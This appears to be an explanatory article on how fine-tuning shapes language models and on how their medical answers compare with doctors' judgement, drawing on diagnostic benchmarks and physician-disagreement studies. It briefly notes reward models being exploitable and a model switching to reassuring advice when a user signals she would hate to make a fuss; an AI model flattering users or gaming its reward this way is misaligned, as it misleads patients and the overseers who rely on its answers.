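# Why fine-tuned language models diverge from expert judgement in specialist domains

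## How is a language model trained, and what counts as agreeing with an expert?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through both phases.

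People now ask these models medical, legal and financial questions, so it matters how closely the answers match what a qualified practitioner would conclude. The answers match in part. The mismatch varies by task and specialty, and models are not worse than doctors across the board. Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among experts. The rest may come from the pretraining corpus, the fine-tuning, or both.

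Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her 67-year-old father could not move his right arm for ten minutes this morning. He is well again, and she asks whether he needs a doctor. He may have had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can come shortly before a stroke. Doctors treat a suspected attack as urgent even when the symptoms have gone. Each stage of the chatbot's training influences the answer she gets.

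### Pretraining

Models work with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training drives down a number called the loss, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning, gives in its standard form:

loss = − Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t)

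The sum runs over the tokens of a text, and training averages it over the corpus. Take the sentence "Sudden weakness in one arm can be a sign of a stroke." If the model gives "stroke" a probability of 0.5 based on the preceding words, the token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives 0.05, the token adds 3.0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable.

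The formula does not measure whether a text is true. Each token of a forum post that tells readers to sleep off a numb arm counts as much as each token of a stroke guideline, unless the developers filter the corpus or give some sources extra weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers may well want a model that recognises the misconception, but they do not want one that repeats it in half of its answers.

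Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only the name and the dates of the presidency. A base model that received the message about the father's arm might continue it with a reply, a second worried message, or the footer of a web forum.

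### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with desired answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than imitate users. For the daughter's message about her father's arm, a trainer might supply a reply such as "This could have been a transient ischaemic attack. He should be assessed today, even though he feels well."

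Fine-tuning datasets have grown quickly. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the early pattern, used about 10,000 examples, mainly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models, including GPT-4o. Through such data, a fine-tuned model can pick up habits that a different model learned in pretraining.

Each example in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model one answer to imitate, but not which of two plausible answers is better or what a bad answer looks like.

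### Learning from preferences

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and feedback-based fine-tuning takes advantage of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model first produces pairs of answers and people choose between them. In the example, answer A might tell the daughter to have her father seen today and explain why. Answer B might be warm and reassuring, and suggest that she keep an eye on him. The choice can depend heavily on whether a neurologist or a member of the public makes it.

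Developers then train a reward model on the choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and a formula from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. If most raters choose the reassuring answer B, B gets the higher score. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so a choice made for medical accuracy has the same effect as one made for tone.

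In the last step the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is normally the model as SFT left it:

maximise: average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, without this penalty the tuned model can drift toward text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

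Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The reward is now implicit. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

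### Checkable answers and rubrics

Current models also learn from rewards that do not involve a choice between two answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program can award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one when the answer can be checked, as in mathematics or a multiple-choice medical exam. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on a related method, explains that this training has the same objective as RLHF and differs only in the source of the reward.

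The daughter's question about her father's arm has no answer key for a program to match. For open questions like this, developers increasingly have another model mark the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Lambert reprints one set of instructions for science questions, under which a rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and negative weights for common mistakes. A rubric for the daughter's question might give 5 points for advising assessment the same day and 3 for naming a possible transient ischaemic attack, and take off 2 for implying that her father is safe because he has recovered.

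A common algorithm for such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training makes the first answer more probable and the others less probable. If all four earn 0, the model has no contrast to learn from. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that their starting model solves in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts.

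Developers now apply these methods over many rounds. Some train separate specialist models for different skills and then merge their abilities into one model. The companies behind the leading models do not publish the full details. Because "fine-tuning" covers several steps, a difference between a base model and its tuned version is not enough to show which step caused it.

### What feedback can change

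The penalised objective has an exact solution, which both Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out:

P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here P₀ is the probability under the starting model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using evidence. In their interpretation, the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

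An example with invented numbers for the father's arm shows how the two interact. Models X and Y start with different probabilities for three answers, then receive the same feedback, which favours seeing a doctor today. β is 0.5 for both models.

| Answer | Reward | X before | X after | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor today | 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Watch him, call if it returns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
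| No doctor needed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The feedback multiplies the odds of "today" against "watch him" by about 7.4 in both models. This makes the urgent answer the usual one in model X, but in model Y the starting odds were so low that the daughter would still get the wrong advice most of the time. The feedback matters as much as the starting odds. If the raters had preferred reassurance and the two top rewards had been swapped, model X would recommend a doctor today in only 4 per cent of its answers and watchful waiting in 96 per cent. The value of β also matters. If it were 2 instead of 0.5, with the original rewards, model X would recommend a doctor today only 30 per cent of the time.

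This kind of feedback therefore changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can be so improbable that it never appears during training and so is never rewarded.

The formula describes the ideal end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it. The formula also depends on the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without one, the optimum is a model that gives only the highest-scoring answer. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have dropped the penalty because a check on a final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model. The starting model still determines which answers appear in the early rounds, but there is then no penalty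 to keep the trained model close to it.

Researchers disagree about how tightly the base model limits the outcome of further training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recounts evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but that the lead often disappears once researchers draw enough samples from the base model. In those cases, the base model could already produce good solutions, but rarely did. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that making a rare good answer more likely can produce a large gain on a benchmark without adding any behaviour that was previously out of reach. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when rewards depend only on the final outcome, any method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many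 reward queries to improve much on the base model.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), however, altered the base model's probabilities directly to test what reinforcement learning could then teach. The model learned an answer much more easily if its starting probability was higher. But when the reward was correct and dense, giving plenty of feedback along the way, training could teach behaviour that the base model had almost no tendency to produce. Few clinical questions have such a reward. Rubrics give partial credit, but they can reproduce the errors of the people or models that wrote them.

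Lambert thinks that a base model determines most of the final model's potential and that light fine-tuning mainly draws this potential out, but he rejects the stronger claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. He expects the "drawing out" description to fit less well as developers spend more computing power on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used about 147,000 processor hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Reinforcement learning's share has risen since. For medical judgement, it seems safest to assume that both stages shape the answer, in proportions that vary by model.

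### Agreement with what?

"Agreeing with an expert" can mean matching one of three targets. One is the correct answer, established by a later fact or an independent test. If a scan and a full examination show that the father had a transient ischaemic attack, an answer that named it was correct, whatever any doctor thought that morning.

Another target is the answer that experts prefer. Researchers ask clinicians to choose between answers, mark them or apply a rubric. The experts' opinion is then the standard, and it covers completeness, tone and caution as well as accuracy. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, reviewed how people grade medical text written by models and found a wide range of methods: yes-or-no items, scales that mostly had three to nine levels, counts of errors, and the number of edits needed to make a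 text acceptable. The method affects the result, because a yes-or-no item can turn a small slip into a failure, while a scale with many levels gives graders more room to disagree. Croxford and colleagues also found that researchers often designed a grading scheme for a single project with only one evaluator, and did not always report whether a second grader would have given the same marks.

The decision that experts recorded is a separate target. Hospital files show what a doctor or nurse did, which depends on more than medical opinion. For example, the nurse may have wanted the father seen at once but booked him in for Thursday because the clinic was full. A model that predicts "Thursday" would then match the record but fail on both of the other targets.

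Different kinds of training also push a model towards different targets. Checkable rewards push it towards the correct answer, when the answer key is right. Human choices push it towards what the raters prefer, and SFT on hospital notes would push it towards recorded decisions. A model can improve on one target and get worse on another, so saying that a model "agrees with doctors" means little unless the target is specified.

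### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other, because they would then often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

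A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means the judges agree less often than they would by chance.

Imagine that an expert and a model each sort 100 messages like the daughter's into urgent and not urgent.

| | Model: urgent | Model: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: urgent | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Expert: not urgent | 15 | 65 | 80 |
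| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 cases, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had kept the same number of "urgent" verdicts but assigned them to cases at random, both would on average have chosen "urgent" in 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of cases and "not urgent" in 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Chance agreement is therefore 0.62, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

The correction is needed because a useless model that called every message "not urgent" would also agree with the expert in 80 cases out of 100. Chance agreement would then be 0.80 as well, so kappa would be 0.

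Kappa treats the expert and the model alike, so it would still be 0.47 if they exchanged places in the table. Currently, the model misses 5 cases that the expert calls urgent and flags 15 as urgent that the expert does not. After the exchange, it would miss 15 urgent cases, which is far more dangerous for patients. Kappa also does not show which judge was right. Two experts seldom reach a kappa of 1 with each other, so a model's score against one doctor needs to be compared with the doctors' scores against one another.

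### Three ways to part from an expert

Each of the 20 disagreements in the table may reflect a different failure. The model may lack the knowledge, in which case it does not connect an arm that briefly stops working with the risk of a stroke, however the question is worded.

The model may instead have the knowledge but weigh it differently than the doctor does. For example, it might list a transient ischaemic attack among the possibilities but say an appointment next week is soon enough, because it gives more weight to the father's recovery than to the risk of a stroke in the next few days. Doctors also disagree with one another in this way, so calling the model's answer an error requires a standard beyond one doctor's opinion.

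The model may also have the relevant knowledge but still give a different answer. It picks the right diagnosis and urgency when the case is written as an exam question, but replies that waiting is fine when the daughter adds that she would hate to make a fuss over nothing. Researchers can detect this by presenting the same case in several forms and comparing the answers, but not from a single kappa score.

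The invented models above give a reason for caution about blaming missing knowledge on pretraining and a changed answer on fine-tuning. Model Y advised waiting 85 per cent of the time, even though its feedback favoured urgency, because its base model had leaned so strongly towards waiting. Model X advised waiting 96 per cent of the time because its raters favoured reassurance. The daughter would read much the same reply from both, and only a comparison with each model's starting point would reveal the different causes.

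## Where do current models match doctors, and where do they part from them?

As of late 2026, the best AI systems name the right diagnosis in difficult written cases more often than generalist doctors do. Their written replies to clinicians' questions also get higher ratings than replies by physicians in the relevant specialty. The systems do worse at listing everything a patient might have and at judging how far one new fact should raise or lower suspicion of a diagnosis. The studies differ in what information the model received, what counted as a good answer and which doctors took part, so each result needs a description of its test.

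### Diagnosing difficult cases step by step

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one of the largest leads over doctors. It is a set of instructions and software that directs an existing language model. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

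Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the system and its test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The test uses 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching series that selects cases for difficulty. Each simulation opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. When the published case contains no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up one that fits, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

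Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. When physicians marked a sample, their Cohen's kappa with the Judge was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the Judge's mark was too low, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the high scores.

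MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another picks the tests that best separate them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The standard version, running on OpenAI's o3, reached 81.9 per cent accuracy at an average cost of $4,735 per case. With only a short prompt, o3 reached 78.6 per cent at $7,850. For o3, the saving was statistically significant but the gain in accuracy was not. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average improvement across developers was 11 percentage points.

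In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the short prompt, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital in the first round, generated a question about hand sanitiser before ordering any test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Its weights were identical in both runs, so missing knowledge did not cause the failure. Nori and colleagues suggest that a model given a short prompt falls back on habits it acquired in fine-tuning for general use, and that the panel may override them. They did not test this against a base model.

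The doctors in the 2025 version were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. On the 56 most recent cases, they averaged 19.9 per cent and the best reached 41. They could not use search engines because the published cases are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had deprived physicians of textbooks, colleagues and other ordinary resources, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. Physicians in the 2026 study had reference materials and still trailed by 47 points on the hardest cases, which answers part of this objection.

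The comparison is still between a system that covers every specialty and one generalist working alone. In practice, a family doctor would refer many of these patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison. They also point out that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected serious disease in everyone would not be penalised for it on such a test, but in a clinic it would send many healthy people for scans.

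The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary work, and on these the system's lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report on the study, adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the orchestrator's gains were limited in emergencies. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

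Memorisation could also have produced high scores. The 2025 study tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1, and the pretraining data for some of them might have included the journal's cases. But most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones.

### Answering clinicians' questions

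Many of the tasks clinicians give a chatbot have no single right answer, such as advising on how to manage a patient, drafting a letter or summarising the evidence. OpenAI built HealthBench Professional, a benchmark released in April 2026, to test such work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reviews in detail the accompanying paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI.

The benchmark has 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 candidates, and 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed to it. Most tasks come from conversations in which physicians used ChatGPT for ordinary clinical, academic or research work. About a third come from red teaming, in which physicians tried to make the model fail. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric and rated the model's performance from 1 to 7. A second physician reviewed the example, and a final round settled ambiguities. The developers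 then over-represented difficult conversations by a factor of about 3.5, so a score of 59 does not mean that a clinician would find 59 per cent of everyday answers satisfactory.

Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe content. GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, checks an answer against each criterion separately. Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so the score drops by 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

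For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians in the matching specialty to answer the same tasks with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Their answers scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that OpenAI built for medical users. Without the workspace, the leading models ranged from a few points above the physicians to several points below. Becker's, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, lists their scores at the launch as 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.2.

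OpenMFM breaks the scores down by type of work:

| Task | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 without the workspace | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 51.0 | about 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

GPT-5.4 led the physicians by about 8 points on advice about patients, with or without the workspace. In writing and documentation, the workspace added nearly 30 points, and without it the model was barely ahead of the physicians. Much of the headline 15-point lead therefore comes from paperwork and from the product around the model. The lead is smaller on patient advice, which is closest to what this comparison is usually taken to measure.

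The gap between the model and physicians also depends on difficulty. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 on typical conversations from ordinary use, compared with 55.7 for the physicians, but the two were statistically tied on the difficult ones.

Newer models score higher. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 63.4 for that model, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are the best results at any effort setting, and all exceed the physicians' 43.7. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, below Fable 5, so a later release is not always better at this work. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because in September 2026 OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in its safety report on Astra after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluations.

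The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI wrote the test, supplied the model that grades it and ran its own products through it. However, one known bias might work against the company. Physicians rated difficulty by how OpenAI's models performed, so the difficult cases may be ones that those models in particular do badly on.

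It is also unclear which skill the scores measure. OpenAI later reported that physicians rated answers from a cheaper model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above physician-written ones for accuracy, clarity and completeness (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*). The medical newsletter AI-Rx objected that such ratings probably measure communication more than clinical reasoning. A model can write out every precaution in seconds, while a doctor answering a colleague may leave out those the colleague already knows and would lose points under a rubric that lists them. Physicians also disagree about whether a given answer meets a given criterion, which limits how precisely any score can be read.

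### Listing what a patient might have

Before settling on a diagnosis, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. For the father whose arm stopped working for ten minutes, the list might include a transient ischaemic attack, a migraine with neurological symptoms, a seizure, low blood sugar and a trapped nerve. Doctors use the list to choose his tests, so they may miss a condition that isn't on it.

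In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases, following the models' reasoning through the stages of each case. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that accuracy was high for the final diagnosis but lower for the differential diagnosis. AI-Rx reports a failure rate of 80 to 100 per cent for differentials.

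That figure depends on how partly correct lists are marked. Suppose the reference list for the father has the five conditions above and a model names all but the trapped nerve. It would score 0.8 with partial credit, but under all-or-nothing marking it would fail, just as if it had named none. A strict criterion would make it easier to understand why models that usually went on to name the right disease failed so often. The failure rates do not show that the lists were useless, or that most of them left out the disease the patient had. Doctors' lists would probably often fail too, so the rate must be compared with a human score before it can count as a gap between models and doctors.

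The contrast between stages is more informative, because the same models worked on the same cases. Rao and colleagues also built a combined score, PrIME-LLM, in which strong final diagnoses do less to offset weak differentials than they would in a plain average. The score is the area of a shape whose corners mark a model's accuracy in five domains of reasoning. If the corners sit on evenly spaced spokes, a model with 0.9 in every domain covers 0.81 of the maximum area. If its accuracy on differentials falls to 0.2, the area drops to 0.56 of the maximum, while a plain average would fall only from 0.90 to 0.76.

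The study was published in April 2026, so its 21 models do not include GPT-6 Astra. Astra's gains on HealthBench Professional do not indicate how it would do in this study, because the two tests score different things.

### Weighing one new fact

A script concordance test isolates a still smaller step in a doctor's reasoning. It presents a short case, a hypothesis and one new piece of information, then asks how the information changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. The answer is a number from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. There is no answer key in the usual sense. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question, and a candidate earns credit according to how many of them chose the same number:

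credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Take the father again. The hypothesis is a transient ischaemic attack, and the new information is that the weakness crept from his fingers to his shoulder over several minutes. Such attacks usually begin suddenly, so a gradual spread points more towards a migraine or a seizure. An invented panel of ten doctors might vote as follows:

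| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2, much less likely | 2 | 0.33 |
| −1, somewhat less likely | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0, no change | 2 | 0.33 |
| +1, somewhat more likely | 0 | 0 |
| +2, much more likely | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers −2 gets the clue's direction right but rates it as close to decisive, and it earns only a third of the credit. The doctors on the panel would average 0.73 if they were scored against their own votes, so a score of about 70 per cent on this kind of test can be near expert level.

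In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions and compared their scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attendings (fully qualified specialists). OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, at 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9 per cent. Several models built for step-by-step reasoning scored below GPT-4o, even though such models usually do better on medical exams. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings.

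The models chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom chose 0, tending to treat a new fact as important even when the panel thought it changed nothing. This resembles the overconfidence that researchers find in other tests of tuned models, and fine-tuning is one suspected cause. The scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, and later models may have improved.

### What separates the tasks

These results suggest that models agree with experts most when the information is complete and an answer key exists, and least when they have to weigh incomplete information. MAI-DxO looks like a counterexample, because it starts with only two or three sentences about the case and still does well.

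The system can soon fill the gaps in its information, though, because the Gatekeeper answers any specific question without omitting symptoms and supplies a plausible result for every test. The system can keep asking until one diagnosis stands out. It has to weigh evidence along the way, but a poorly chosen test adds to the bill without lowering the accuracy score. A script concordance test instead scores how candidates weigh evidence, and they cannot ask for more information.

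Results from emergency medicine are harder to fit to this pattern. In another 2026 study in *Science*, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested OpenAI's o1, an older model than o3, on real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that they graded its diagnoses at three moments, from the first assessment in the emergency department up to admission to the hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that such models may be especially useful as a second opinion early in care, when little information is available.

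Incomplete information alone therefore does not explain where models fall behind. The emergency study and the MAI-DxO studies both mark a diagnosis against an answer that later evidence established. A model can score well on them by naming the most likely disease, even if it is far too confident in it. Differentials and script concordance questions also require a model to consider less likely possibilities and give each clue about as much weight as experienced doctors do. HealthBench Professional falls between these two kinds of test. It has no single right answer, but its rubrics give credit for stating the relevant points, and the lead over physicians disappears on the difficult cases from ordinary use.

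OpenAI's o3 took both kinds of test. With only a short prompt, it was right in 78.6 per cent of the journal cases, about four times the generalists' rate, but it scored below senior residents and attendings on script concordance. Newer models might still explain part of the difference between the tests, since the latest results for MAI-DxO come from 2026 and the script concordance scores from 2025. The doctors in the two comparisons also differed. The generalists worked on rare diseases from every specialty without reference books, while the attendings answered questions scored against the judgement of experienced doctors like themselves. Some of the reversal probably comes from the choice of doctors, and separating that from the effect of the task would require the same doctors and the same model to take both tests.

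## How often do experts disagree with each other?

Doctors often reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites earlier research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75 per cent of the time overall, and 48 per cent on borderline samples. For diagnoses of major depression, clinicians had a kappa of only 0.28. A model that disagrees with one doctor in a quarter of cases may therefore be doing no worse than a second doctor would, and that part of the gap doesn't need to be explained by pretraining or fine-tuning.

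### Physicians grading the same answers

HealthBench, the predecessor of HealthBench Professional, includes chatbot answers that more than one physician graded. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a single criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases. A case might combine the daughter's message about her father's arm, a chatbot's reply and the criterion "advises assessment the same day". The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

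The physicians said yes 77 per cent of the time, so they would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases by chance alone. Treating every case as if it had two graders gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is modest for a yes-or-no question about a text that both physicians have in front of them.

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's automatic grader, did about as well as the physicians at this task. It scored 0.71 overall on macro F1, which gives yes and no verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

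### Level noise and pattern noise

*Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) divides unwanted variation in professional judgement by its source. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to medicine. Level noise is a difference in how strict people are on average, as when one doctor sends more patients to hospital than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. For example, a doctor who usually sends few patients to hospital might send one whose arm was briefly weak, because she once missed a stroke.

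Pattern noise can be stable, meaning the doctor would give the same verdict next month, or it can come from passing influences such as fatigue, when it is called occasion noise. In one study that Dlugos and colleagues review, surgeons judged 19 test cases and then judged them again later. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much each source contributes to the variation in physicians' marks in HealthBench. They counted a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and measured how much the marks varied around their average. Their statistical model adjusts for each physician's general leniency and for how often answers meet each of the 34 criteria. The remainder is the variation that these two adjustments don't explain.

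| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Level noise, the variation that comes from some physicians being stricter than others, is small. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict, lenient or erratic physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation due to the criterion is not disagreement, because a demanding criterion draws more "no" verdicts from everyone. The criterion explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

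Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as pattern noise, including occasion noise, which overstates the disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the individual reply, so the remainder also includes variation caused by differences between replies. For example, if two physicians agree that reply A advises same-day assessment and reply B does not, the marks vary between replies even though the physicians agree.

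The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no marks, the variance between two graders of the same case is half their disagreement rate, so a rate of 22 per cent gives a variance of 0.11, or about 61 per cent of the total. Subtracting the 2.4 per cent for leniency leaves about 59 per cent as pattern noise. The other 23 points or so of the remainder come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

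Even the 59 per cent mixes real differences of view with chance. In 94 per cent of cases there were exactly two graders, so a disagreement means one said yes and the other said no. The two physicians may hold opposite views that they would repeat every time, or both may be unsure. If each would say yes on seven days out of ten, they would split 42 per cent of the time without differing in their views. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate these possibilities. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise (variation in the same person's judgement from one occasion to another) might make up 20 to 40 per cent of the remainder, but they extrapolate from a study of pathologists who matched their own earlier reading of borderline biopsies only 53 per cent of the time.

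### Missing information matters more than medical uncertainty

It would be natural to expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is unsettled. HealthBench offers a way to check, because a separate group process among physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and more information would resolve it. Irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical ambiguity. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases:

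| Uncertainty in the conversation | Disagreement | Odds compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Experts disagree in 28.0% of cases when information is missing and in 13.2% when there is no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement (cases with disagreement divided by cases without) are about two and a half times as high when information is missing.

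The daughter's message shows how this could happen. She does not mention whether her father has an irregular heartbeat or has had a similar episode before, so one physician may picture a healthy man and another a man with heart disease, and they may grade the same reply differently as a result. If the message included these details, both physicians would be grading the reply for the same patient.

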